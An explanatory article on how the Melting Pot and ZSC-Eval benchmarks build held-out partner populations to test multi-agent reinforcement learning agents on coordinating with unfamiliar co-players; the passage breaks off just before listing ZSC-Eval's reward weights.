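# Held-out partner populations in Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval

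## Why agents are tested with partners they did not train with

A held-out partner population is a set of computer-controlled players that researchers keep out of an agent's training and use only to test it. Researchers use these populations in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a game. An agent can score very well with the players it trained with and very badly with others, and researchers use held-out partners to measure that difference. Two public test suites include ready-made partners. DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ZSC-Eval, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS published in 2024.

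### Agents, rewards and co-players

An *agent* is a program that acts in an *environment* step by step. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into the next action, or into probabilities over the possible actions. A *reward* is a number given for an action in a particular situation, and the *return* is the total reward over a whole game (many authors count later rewards slightly less). *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement learning* is the class of methods for finding such a policy, mostly by trying actions and making the ones that led to reward more likely.

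In a two-agent game, the return depends on both agents' policies. Let J(π, σ) be the expected return when policy π plays with policy σ. The *best response* to σ is the policy π that maximizes J(π, σ), and it can change completely when σ changes. An agent's *co-players* are the other agents in the game, usually called *partners* when the game is cooperative.

Games also differ in how the players' rewards are related. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so they want the same outcome and only need to coordinate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between the two. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a mixed-motive game called Clean Up, in which players earn reward by picking berries. The berries stop growing if the river gets too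 dirty, but players earn nothing directly for cleaning it.

A learning agent needs co-players, and the easiest one to supply is the agent itself. In *self-play*, an agent trains only with copies of itself or with agents that are learning alongside it. This method produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it has a flaw in cooperative games that a very small example can show.

### How agents trained together settle on conventions

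Two cooks meet head-on in a narrow kitchen corridor on every trip. Each steps to their own left or right. The team scores 1 if both choose the same side and get past each other, and 0 if they bump.

| | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook steps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Cook steps right** | 0 | 1 |

Passing on the left is no better than passing on the right. If a policy trained by self-play happens to start out stepping left 52% of the time, then with a copy of itself as partner, left scores 0.52 on average and right scores 0.48, so the learning rule makes left a little more frequent. This raises the average score for left in the next round, and the process repeats until both cooks always step left and score 1 at every meeting. A second training run that happens to start at 48% ends up always stepping right.

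The cooks in each pair score perfectly with each other, but a cook from one pair bumps into a cook from the other every time. If half of all training runs settle on each side of the corridor, two cooks from different runs score 0.5 on average. A person would sidestep after the first bump, but a trained cook may well keep bumping, because bumps no longer happened by the end of its training and so nothing preserved its ability to recover from them.

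Agents trained separately coordinate less often when there are more conventions to choose from. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten identical levers, where two players earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Strangers can only guess, and earn 0.1 on average. If one lever is instead worth 0.9, two strangers who guess among the other nine earn about 0.11 on average, while two who both choose that lever earn 0.9. Self-play never picks it, because a pair that trains together can always do better with one of the others. In the experiment, self-play agents scored 1.0 in training and failed entirely with separately trained ones.

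*Zero-shot coordination* (ZSC) means cooperating with an unseen partner without further training. Hu and colleagues addressed a narrower problem than most later users of the term. They assumed that the partner's designers were also preparing for unseen partners, so both sides could reason their way to the 0.9 lever. Someone who wants an agent to work with people, or with any robot another firm sells, cannot assume this.

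According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), self-play does well at chess because all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents, so it doesn't matter which one an agent learns. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two examples to show how a human's mistake affects the agent. In the competitive example, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative example, the agent counts on the human to do their part and expects 8 points, but both get 1, the worst possible outcome, when the human errs. A partner who simply has different habits can lower the shared score in the same way.

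Carroll and colleagues also built the simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that much of this field still uses. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, dish up the soup and deliver it for 20 points. On a ring-shaped layout, the self-play agents had learned to rely on traffic running in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. On another layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the human filled the bottom one.

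Those results date from 2019, and for several years newer methods narrowed the gap without closing it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) introduced a harder version of the kitchen, in which cooks see only part of the room. It found that self-play agents placed an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal that only their training partners understood. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong recipe. On one of the simpler layouts, self-play agents scored an average of 172 with their own training partner and 36 with agents from other runs of the same method. On a layout where partners must agree on a signal during play, they averaged 145 and −81.

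In late 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) had large language models use a programming environment to write cooks, as code, that would work with independently written partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play. Claude Fable 5.1's cooks averaged 200 when paired with themselves and 196 when paired with cooks from other runs, on the layout where self-play training had scored 172 and 36. Claude Opus 5's cooks still dropped from 209 to 120 on one layout, but cooks from different model families were also compatible. Self-play training therefore seems to fail with new partners less because agents practise with themselves than because they start from random behaviour and follow the reward blindly. The coding agents were told the real goal in words, and they presumably shared background knowledge about what a sensible cook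 does.

### A new co-player is a new test

None of this shows up in the training score, which is perfect for the left-passing cooks. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers who don't test agents with unfamiliar partners may mistake the agents' growing adaptation to one another for general improvement.

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, it has long been standard to test the program on examples it did not train on. An image classifier, for instance, is judged by its score on photographs that were set aside before training. Leibo and colleagues wanted to test multi-agent learning the same way, but adding a test environment takes much more work than labelling another picture. They compare it to designing a new computer game.

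One agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. Once the co-players' policies are fixed, they are part of the problem an agent has to solve, so replacing them changes the problem even if the map stays the same. For example, a cook that always passes on the left faces a different test with a left-passing partner than with a right-passing one, even in the same kitchen. A laboratory can therefore train a batch of bots by reinforcement learning, keep them out of all further training, and use them as test items, much as the ImageNet image-recognition challenge used its test images.

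The comparison with photographs is imperfect because test photographs normally come from the same collection as the training photographs, so nobody has to decide what they should look like. No such collection exists for co-players, so whoever builds the test must decide what kind of unfamiliar co-player the agent will meet. The usefulness of the score depends on how good that decision is.

### Earlier choices of test partner

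Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, took up that decision directly. In their terms the training method determines which partners an agent learns with, the eventual application determines which ones it meets, and a test is useful to the extent that its partners resemble the second group. They graded the kinds of partner that earlier work on *Overcooked* had used:

| Test partner | Repeatable | Cost | Extends to new games | Unlike training partners | Diverse | Fits deployment |
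|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | no | high | not rated | yes | yes | yes |
| Human proxies | yes | medium | weakly | yes | no | no |
| Self-play agents | yes | low | strongly | no | no | no |
| Agents from other ZSC methods | yes | low | moderately | no | no | no |
| Rule-based agents | yes | high | weakly | yes | yes | yes |
| Random agents | yes | low | strongly | yes | no | no |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | yes | low | strongly | yes | yes | yes |

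The most direct way to test an agent that will work with people is to pair it with people. But studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so a team that changes its algorithm every week cannot rerun one after each change.

Human proxies are models that imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues made the most widely used ones from about 16 games per kitchen layout. They split the recordings in half and trained an imitation model on each half, one for the agents to practise with and the other to test them. The proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team added a rule that forces a random action after three steps in the same spot. Unlike people, proxies also do not learn during a game. When 60 human participants took the proxy's place, the agents trained on human data still did better overall, but by a smaller margin than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues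 guess that the participants worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them. If so, testing with a proxy understates how well a rigid agent would do with people. Wang and colleagues instead criticise proxies for failing to reproduce the variety of human play.

Self-play agents are easy to produce, since each new random seed yields another partner. But Wang and colleagues compared two pools of self-play agents trained from different seeds and found them much alike. Several popular training methods start by building such a pool, so self-play agents used as unfamiliar test partners resemble the partners seen in training. Testing with agents from other ZSC methods creates a related problem. In a round-robin, an agent may be paired with its own training partners or even itself, and dropping those games means that the agents are no longer all tested with the same partners.

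The only drawback of rule-based agents is labour, because a programmer has to script each one by hand for every new game. Random agents, which are untrained networks, take no work to make and are certainly unfamiliar, but they cannot cook, and a test of cooperation needs partners that can do the task.

The grades in this table call for some caution because they are judgements rather than measurements. Wang and colleagues, who assigned them, also built the entry in the last row, which gets the best grade in every column. They concede in their conclusion that their partners do not fully represent the ones an agent will meet in deployment. They are also not quite consistent about rule-based agents, giving them full marks for diversity in the table but doubting in an appendix that hand-written rules can be diverse enough in complex games. ZSC-Eval gets better grades than scripted bots only for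 how little work it takes and how easily it can be extended. That advantage is plausible, because specifying a partner's preferences takes less work than programming everything it does.

Researchers still use the older kinds of partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests its agents with partners from rival methods, human proxies and people. Chirra and colleagues cite ZSC-Eval for the point that a held-out, diverse population is not necessarily representative. In their own held-out tests, which used the card game Hanabi, they included only bots directly tied to human play.

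### The two suites

*Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the earlier of the two suites on 14 July 2021, with 21 games and more than 85 test situations. The games take two to sixteen players, mostly around eight, and range from pure competition to pure common interest. Version 2.0, from 2022, has over 50 games and over 250 test situations, most of them mixed-motive. A *substrate* is a game without its players, and a *scenario* is a substrate in which pre-trained bots fill some of the player slots. Researchers may train on the substrates however they like, but never on the scenarios. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, who cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, after a few good years, most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers in both cases, and they should also pass the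 test of "what if everyone behaved like that?" The suite's name refers to the mixing of two populations, as when people from many cultures immigrate to the same place.

ZSC-Eval is narrower and tests only cooperation, in two-player *Overcooked* kitchens and in a Google Research Football drill where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. When Wang and colleagues began, there were many algorithms for zero-shot coordination but no agreed way to rank them, since each kind of test partner could favour a different method. They therefore asked how to choose test partners and score algorithms so that the ranking would hold for the partners an algorithm meets later. They start with partners that each pursue the game's reward plus a sampled preference, such as one for handling plates.

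Researchers were still using both suites in late 2026. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested agents that often lose sight of their partner. For a cooking game, they followed ZSC-Eval's approach by building 24 candidate partners per layout and keeping 12 that behaved differently from one another. For a two-player version of Melting Pot's mining game, they used three of the suite's official bots. Their method ranked first in both games, but they caution against comparing scores between them because the partners came from different sources.

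## How Melting Pot assembles its scenarios and builds its bots

A Melting Pot scenario consists of a substrate, a pool of bots, and a fixed list of the player slots that the bots fill. The agents under test take the remaining slots.

### From a substrate to a scenario

Leibo and colleagues define a substrate as a partially observable Markov game for N players. In a *Markov game*, the current state and the players' current actions determine the probabilities of what happens next. *Partially observable* means that no player sees the whole state. In most substrates, an agent sees nine rows of squares ahead of it, one row behind and five columns to either side. Each player gets its own reward. The agents aren't given the rules, so they have to discover what earns reward by playing.

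Melting Pot tests a population rather than a single agent. Formally, a focal population f is a probability distribution over policies. If a laboratory trains eight agents together, f can simply be those eight agents with a probability of 1/8 each. The bots form a distribution of their own, g. A vector c = (c₁, …, c_N) of ones and zeros marks the slots. For every slot with a 1, the software draws a policy from f, and for every slot with a 0 it draws one from g. If m of the N slots are focal, the result of the test is the *focal per-capita return*:

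R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) · Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

Here M is the substrate, Rᵢ is player i's total reward over one game, and E is the average over the draws of policies and over chance events in the game. Since cᵢ is 0 for a bot, the sum excludes the bots' rewards. A later step puts returns from scenarios with very different rewards on a common scale.

The split of slots between focal players and bots determines a scenario's mode. In resident mode the focal players outnumber the bots, and in visitor mode the bots outnumber them. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each, which Leibo and colleagues call half-and-half mode.

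An eight-player example from the substrate Pure Coordination in the Matrix shows why the split matters. Players collect resources in three colours and earn reward when they meet someone who has collected the same colour. No colour is better than another. Suppose the focal agents all settled on red during training, while the bots all collect green.

| Invented numbers | Resident mode | Visitor mode |
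|---|---|---|
| Vector c | (1,1,1,1,1,1,0,0) | (1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) |
| Focal slots, m | 6 | 1 |
| Returns of the focal players | 11, 9, 10, 12, 8, 10 | 1 |
| Returns of the bots | 2, 2 | 12 each |
| **Focal per-capita return** | **60 / 6 = 10** | **1 / 1 = 1** |
| Average over all eight players | 64 / 8 = 8 | 85 / 8 = 10.6 |

In resident mode, the red collectors mostly meet each other, so the two bots have little effect on them. In visitor mode, the same policy earns almost nothing because the lone focal agent keeps collecting the wrong colour. An agent that watched the others and switched to green could have earned about as much as the bots. Averaging over all eight players would hide this failure, since the seven bots collect the same colour and earn a lot whatever the visitor does. The table covers one game in each mode, whereas an actual test averages many games, with players drawn afresh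 for each.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes resident mode as a test of whether a population can absorb strangers and keep cooperating, and visitor mode as a test of whether an individual can adapt to an unfamiliar culture. A population needs to do well in both. The paper notes that behaviour which works for a few players often fails when many adopt it. For example, one player who overharvests a shared field may do little harm, but a whole group doing so can ruin it.

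### Universalization and the penalty on fixed jobs

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues also included a type of test without bots. In *universalization mode*, the software draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every slot, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, has seven players. Training might produce two agents that always clean and five that always eat, and together they would do well. But seven copies of an eater would run out of fruit because nobody cleans the river, and seven copies of a cleaner would grow plenty of fruit that nobody picks. When every player uses the same policy, only a policy that does some of both gets a good result. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, one population averaged 238 in training on a chemistry game but 1.5 in universalization mode, because its members had learned specialized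 jobs.

Anyone could build this mode into training, since it needs no held-out bots. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it as a way to diagnose failures rather than a test of generalization. The mode seems to have largely disappeared from the suite since then. Agapiou and colleagues define only resident and visitor mode for version 2.0, and the list of aims on Google DeepMind's current project page no longer includes the question about everyone behaving alike.

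Ordinary scenarios also penalize fixed jobs, though less severely. In Leibo and colleagues' training runs, all the agents took part in every game, so the two cleaners in the example would always be present. At test time, the software picks an agent for each focal slot independently, so the same agent can fill several slots and the cleaners may be left out. With seven draws, the chance of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁷, or about 9%. With four focal slots and three bots that never clean, it is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and no fruit grows in those games.

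Leibo and colleagues deliberately chose this rule, under which a training algorithm can't control which agents play together and so can't assign each of them a permanent job. Agents can still divide the work if they react to what the others are doing during the game, or if the population has enough specialists that a random draw will usually include some. The rule suits their example of self-driving cars, where no manufacturer decides which of its cars meet at a junction. It is less fair to a team that will always be deployed as a whole, such as a fixed crew of warehouse robots, because a low score would partly reflect the random grouping, which the team will never face in use.

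### Roles, and the size of the suite

The first version fully supported only games in which every player had the same kinds of observation and action. Agapiou and colleagues added *roles* in version 2.0, so that players can differ in what they see and what they can do. In the two-player game Daycare, for example, the parent can pick from both trees and shrubs but cannot see which kind of fruit the child likes. The child knows what it likes but can reach only the shrubs and cannot tell them from trees.

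To support roles, the formalism now gives each substrate a *substrate factory*, a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game with one slot for each. Researchers can use the factory freely in training, but each scenario's particular list of roles and its bots are held out. The population they submit is a distribution f(· | r), which supplies policies for each role r. The number of players can also vary between scenarios. In a trading game called Fruit Market, eight focal apple farmers meet eight banana-farming bots in one scenario, and a single apple farmer joins an economy of 11 bots in another.

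The suite Leibo and colleagues released in 2021 had about four scenarios per substrate. Version 2.0 has about five, and Google DeepMind now reports over 256 scenarios in total.

### Specifying and training a bot

Leibo and colleagues built bots in three steps, which they call specification, training and quality control. Trivedi and colleagues followed the same steps for the new bots in their contest.

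The designer first decides how the bot should behave, then looks for a reward that will produce this behaviour. Every substrate emits *events*, signals that something has happened, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple. An event can also depend on where it happened or who was involved. The designer attaches a *pseudoreward* to some of these events, which is a reward used only to train the bot and not part of the real game. For Capture the Flag, Leibo and colleagues gave bots 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. In the real game, only the result counts, and agents that act at random rarely capture a flag, so the bots get much more guidance than the agents that will later face them.

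Changing the pseudoreward can produce a different kind of opponent. In King of the Hill, a team scores for every moment it controls the hill at the centre of the map. Some bots trained on that reward and learned to stay near the hill. Others earned points only for zapping an opponent while their own team held the hill, and one group learned to wait where opponents re-enter the game and zap them as they appeared. Both strategies work under the real rules, but they require different defences.

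Pseudorewards can even create partners for a skill that no existing agent has. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room of apples has two entrances, so two players have to guard one each and trust each other not to strip the trees. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents very rarely learn this. They drew an invisible line down the middle of each room and penalized bots for crossing it during training. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, so each guarded its own entrance and harvested its own half sustainably, as agents do in rooms that one player can defend. An agent that understood trust would find these bots reliable partners, although they have no general grasp of it themselves.

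The designer's main decision during training is which other agents the bot trains with. A bot trained only with bots like itself could play badly when it meets the focal agents, making the scenario useless as a test. Leibo and colleagues therefore include some training partners that are likely to behave as the focal agents will. In Running with Scissors, a spatial version of rock, paper, scissors, they trained specialists in each of the three moves alongside "free" bots that received the game's true reward. The free bots usually do not appear in the final scenario.

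A bot's training partners can also shape its behaviour, without any special reward for the bot itself. Agapiou and colleagues wanted aggressive bots for their Territory games, in which players claim walls by painting them, so they trained ordinary bots alongside others that earned extra reward for zapping. The ordinary bots became quick to fight but kept claiming walls, because that was still their only source of reward. Rewarding them directly for zapping might have produced bots that did little else.

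Agapiou and colleagues needed less work to make a weaker partner for the cooking games. Their "semi-skilled apprentice" is a copy of a skilled chef saved earlier in its training. Several of the maps also have another scenario in which the partner never moves.

To test each candidate bot, Leibo and colleagues have it play 10 to 30 games with a fixed set of other bots, usually some from its own training run and some from elsewhere. They check that a bot rewarded for some event does pursue that event, and they discard the ones that don't. They give no numerical pass mark. This many games is enough to catch a bot that was meant to clean but doesn't, but can easily miss an occasional lapse. A bot that misbehaves in one game out of 20 has a 60% chance of getting through 10 games without a lapse, and a 21% chance of getting through 30.

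The designers also keep some bots that play their roles imperfectly. In Hidden Agenda, where crewmates must identify an impostor, Agapiou and colleagues describe the crewmate bots as not particularly good at voting or at spotting the impostor.

### How a script steers a Puppet

A single reward is often not enough. A designer can easily reward a bot for cleaning, but a bot that cleans only while others do has to adapt to what happens. For such cases, Leibo and colleagues use a network they call a *Puppet*, which can carry out several simple behaviours. A short hand-written program selects the behaviour at each moment, using only rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour".

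Each simple behaviour has a goal, such as cleaning or eating. The network receives the current goal as a *one-hot vector*, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen goal. It converts this vector g into a list of learned numbers, e(g), called an embedding. The embedding goes into the network's memory module together with what the bot sees. From there the network produces several internal policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The bot acts on a weighted mixture of them:

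π(a | x) = Σ_z α_z(e) · π_z(a | x)

In this formula, a is an action and x is what the bot has observed. The weights α_z depend on the embedding, and the softmax function makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1.

Suppose a bot with two internal policies is standing in front of a dirty river. In this invented example, policy 1 picks the cleaning action with probability 0.8, and policy 2 with probability 0.1. If the goal "clean" gives the policies weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the bot cleans with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the goal "eat" reverses the weights, the probability drops to 0.17. The network learns in training which internal policy belongs to which goal, so the designer doesn't have to specify it.

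While the Puppet trains, its goal switches at random intervals, and it earns reward for following whichever goal is active. It therefore practices dropping one activity partway through and starting another. After training, the script sets the goals. The design borrows from Feudal Networks, an earlier architecture in which one part of a network sets goals for another, but a Puppet's goals come from outside the network.

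Combining a script with a trained network makes the bot easier to build. The network has learned to walk, turn and aim from pixels, so the programmer doesn't have to script those actions. The script provides conditional cooperation, which is hard to learn from a reward for one event. It also responds to events reported by the game, so the bot doesn't have to infer what the other players are doing from its own limited view.

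### Three pools

Clean Up has one of the most varied pools. Version 2.0 has nine scenarios for it, always with seven players:

| Bots | Focal players and bots | What the bots do | What the focal players should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 3 and 4 | Clean, and rarely eat | Eat |
| Free riders | 4 and 3 | Eat, and never clean | Do all the cleaning, preferably together |
| Turn-takers (two scenarios) | 3 and 4 | Alternate every 200 steps, starting with either cleaning or eating | Clean while the bots eat |
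| Reciprocator | 6 and 1 | Cleans while at least two others clean | Have at least two players clean some of the time |
| Suspicious reciprocators (three scenarios) | 5 and 2, 6 and 1, or 2 and 5 | Clean only after at least three others do | Get enough players cleaning to set them off |
| "Nice" reciprocator | 6 and 1 | Cleans for the first 200 steps, then reciprocates | Clean enough to keep it going |

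No fixed behavior does well in every scenario on this list. Focal agents that always eat make the right choice among altruists, but they get nothing among free riders because nobody cleans. The two turn-taking scenarios differ only in what the bots do first, yet this is enough to make some reasonable strategies fail. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates until another player fails to cooperate, then never cooperates again. If the bots start by eating, this agent treats them as free riders and stops cleaning just before the bots' turn to clean.

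Reciprocators can make an otherwise efficient policy fail. Fruit production is usually most efficient when two players clean at once. In one scenario of the 2021 version, a single suspicious bot cleans only if two others are already cleaning, so its help brings the number of cleaners to three. If an agent has learned to go back to the fruit whenever there are more than two cleaners, it leaves the river. The bot then leaves too, because only one other player is still cleaning, and that player can't keep up with the pollution alone. The focal players would do better to keep all three cleaning, even though that is one more than is usually efficient.

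Agapiou and colleagues made the reciprocators stricter in version 2.0. The ordinary ones now need two other cleaners instead of one, and the suspicious ones need three instead of two. They also shortened the turn-takers' shifts from 250 steps to 200. Such changes are easy to make when a script controls the bot, because they only require changing a number in a rule. Because of these changes, results from the two versions are not directly comparable, even where a scenario has kept its name.

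In one of the new scenarios, two focal players visit five suspicious reciprocators. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the focal side only has to clean once, with at least three individuals, after which the bots will keep each other cleaning. Since there are only two focal players, either the bots are less strict than described or the scenario is much harder than its designers intended.

The prisoner's dilemma pool tests how agents respond to retaliation. In this substrate, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" resources and then confront one another, and each player's mix of resources determines how it plays. In version 2.0, two full cooperators earn 3 each and two full defectors earn 1 each. When a full defector meets a full cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Some bots always cooperate and others always defect. The *k-strikes* bots cooperate until other players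 have defected against them k times, then defect for the rest of the game. The eight-player version has separate scenarios in which k is 1 for all the bots, 2 for all the bots, or a mixture of 1, 2 and 3.

Against this mixture of bots, an agent that doesn't know k earns more on average by always cooperating than by testing a bot with one defection. Suppose an agent meets the same bot ten times. If it always cooperates, it earns 30. If it defects at the first meeting and the bot tolerates this, it earns 5 + 9 × 3 = 32. If the bot has k = 1, it retaliates from then on, and the agent earns at most 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. When the three values of k are equally likely, a single trial defection therefore averages 26 at best. An agent that already knew k could take advantage of the more tolerant bots.

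After enough defections, the bots that Leibo and colleagues used in 2021 defected against everyone, not just whoever had defected against them, so one greedy focal agent could set off retaliation across the whole group. Leibo and colleagues also noticed that because every game lasted 1,000 steps, the best plan was probably to cooperate until just before the end and then defect, when no time remained for retaliation. In version 2.0, the game has a 10% chance of ending after each 100-step interval beyond step 1,000, which makes the end harder to predict.

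The two-player version has ten scenarios, and some of the bots behave alike at first. One partner always defects. Another starts by defecting but, if the focal agent punishes it, switches to tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. The focal agent should defect against both at first, but it has to notice if its partner switches and then start cooperating.

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants in three colours and can replant unripe berries in any colour. The more plants there are of one colour, the faster each of them ripens. Players earn 2 for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agapiou and colleagues picked the bots for this game from a wider set according to how much they tended to plant red or green, instead of starting from a pseudoreward for a particular colour. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer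 red join 12 bots that plant green.

The focal players should give in and plant green, because berries ripen faster when more plants share a colour. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If all the plants are unripe, about 0.20 berries ripen per step across the field when each colour has 116 plants, and 0.61 when all 348 are green. For a player who prefers red, an all-green crop is therefore worth 0.61 points per step, more than twice the 0.27 from a stalemate with evenly mixed colours. In a companion scenario, the 12 bots plant red, so the same four players get the colour they prefer without any effort. An agent that always plants red would do well there but badly among the green planters.

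### What decides which bots go into a pool

In all three cases, the designers thought of a social situation an agent ought to handle and then made bots to create it. Even the Harvest bots, which Agapiou and colleagues selected by their measured behaviour, had to suit a situation the designers already had in mind. Nobody calculated how different the bots in a pool are from one another, or what share of the possible co-players they represent. Quality control checks each bot against its own specification, not against the rest of the pool.

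The closest thing to an overview of the suite is a table marking the concepts each substrate involves, such as reciprocity, deception and free riding. Leibo and colleagues call it a rough guide and warn against reading it as a serious attempt at classification. The table also describes the games rather than the bots, so a mark for reciprocity under Clean Up doesn't show how many kinds of reciprocating bot an agent will meet there.

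An advantage of this approach is that a bad result suggests what went wrong, because every scenario comes with a plain description and usually with a reason why one response is better than another. An average over anonymous opponents could not support that kind of diagnosis. Agapiou and colleagues sometimes design scenarios to be interpreted together. In the Territory games, one scenario adds a single idle bot to a group of focal agents, and another puts one focal agent among idle bots, with the whole map free to claim. A population that does well in the first and poorly in the second probably didn't notice the idle player.

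Designing bots by hand can also produce strategies that automatic methods might rarely find. Random variation in rewards is unlikely to produce a bot that forgives two defections and retaliates after the third, yet people easily recognize this type of player. The trustworthy partners in Commons Harvest exist only because someone thought to attach a penalty to an invisible line. I expect this variety to matter more than an even spread of small differences in mixed-motive games, where an agent's main difficulty is often working out what sort of player it is dealing with.

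The drawback is that nobody knows which kinds of co-player are missing. Leibo and colleagues could name the kinds of game they had left out, including games that involve language, turn-based games and games with realistic physics. They offer no such list for co-players, and without a measure of coverage it is hard to see how they could. In Clean Up, for example, players can zap one another out of play for a while, and a group of people might well use this against someone who never cleans. None of the nine Clean Up scenario descriptions mentions a bot that does so, although the designers did include punishing bots elsewhere in the suite, for example in a coin-collecting game.

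The number of scenarios is a poor guide to coverage, because many are variations on one idea. Three of the Pure Coordination scenarios differ only in which colour the bots collect. Including all three is sensible, since an agent that knows only red would pass one and fail two, but together they add only one kind of co-player. Agapiou and colleagues also reused the same five situations in three games: visiting cooperators, visiting defectors, receiving one cooperator, receiving one defector, and finding the only cooperator in a group. In the description for the gift-giving game, the advice for finding the cooperator is to look for a player mining gold, which was evidently copied from the mining game, since the gift-giving game has no gold.

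A designer may also be wrong about what counts as a good response. When Agapiou and colleagues wrote the scenarios for the Commons Harvest games with closed rooms, they assumed that the best plan is to seize a room and keep everyone else out. They acknowledge that taking turns might produce just as much fruit and share it more equally, although they have never seen agents learn to do it. Leibo and colleagues designed the process so that other researchers could add bots and scenarios, but those researchers would also have to rely on their own ideas about which co-players the suite lacks.

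## How ZSC-Eval generates partners from behaviour preferences

Melting Pot's designers decide what each bot should do, whereas Wang and colleagues specify only what a ZSC-Eval partner might like or dislike. A learning algorithm then produces behaviour that fits those preferences. From a short list of events and weights, they generate up to 194 candidate partners for a kitchen.

### Can a reward function describe a partner?

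Wang and colleagues assume that reward functions can describe the partners an agent will meet in deployment. If so, training a policy to maximize the right reward should produce something close to each partner. They cite in support the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward. The hypothesis is disputed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) neither accepts nor rejects it outright but specifies the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas.

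Even if the hypothesis is true, it is about goals, and a test partner has to reproduce behaviour. Two people with the same goal can play very differently if one is tired or has never seen the game.

Stable preferences fit the assumption best, and they matter in practice. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where onion soup and tomato soup are both worth 20 points, but the tomatoes are farther away. Agents trained with three standard methods learned to cook only onion soup. Some human participants preferred tomatoes anyway, and the agents sometimes ruined their tomato soup by adding onions to the pot.

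Yu and colleagues also proved that rewards can, in principle, describe much more than a preference for tomatoes. For any policy that assigns fixed probabilities to the actions in each situation, they construct a reward function that makes the policy optimal, given a teammate that is itself responding optimally to it. Roughly, the more often the policy takes an action in a situation, the more reward that action gets there, after an adjustment for what happens later. The proof also gives the learner a bonus for keeping its choices random, because otherwise it would always take the best action. With the bonus, the result also covers policies that make occasional mistakes, such as a cook who fumbles one onion in ten.

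However, such a reward may need a separate number for every combination of situation and action, in which case it is little more than the policy in another form. ZSC-Eval's rewards consist of weights on a few events, so the proof doesn't show that they can describe any particular person.

Several common kinds of human behaviour are therefore hard to fit:

- **Error.** A weight can make a partner dislike onions, but no weight makes it misjudge the cooking time or forget a soup on the stove. Its mistakes are those of an imperfectly trained network. The software even rules out some typical human slips, such as repeatedly walking into a counter, because this speeds up training.
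- **Fatigue.** The weights stay the same throughout a game. A partner can like standing still, but it can't start to like it halfway through.
- **Learning during play.** Yu and colleagues limit their result to people who are "non-adaptive and consistent". They also gave their own preference-driven partners networks without memory, so these partners react to the current state of the kitchen and not to what the other cook did earlier.

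The partners' lack of learning probably has the largest effect on test results. As with human proxies, the ego agent has to do all the adapting, so a rigid agent may score worse than it would with people. Abel and colleagues list another, related dogma: treating learning as the search for a solution instead of as adaptation.

Partners can also be based on human biases instead of preferences. In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal (2024) trained an *Overcooked* agent with partners that had known human biases and limitations. The agent did better than agents whose training partners lacked these biases. The same idea could presumably supply test partners, though someone would still have to choose the biases.

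### Events and weights

Each ZSC-Eval partner has its own reward function:

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σⱼ wⱼ · φⱼ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the combination of actions the players take, and r is the game's own reward. The feature φⱼ is 1 if event j happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is a bonus for the event if positive and a penalty if negative. Each weight must be between −20 and 20 inclusive, and at most three can be nonzero. Wang and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights to exclude unusual behaviour.

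They sample the weights from short lists of values. These are the lists for *Overcooked*:

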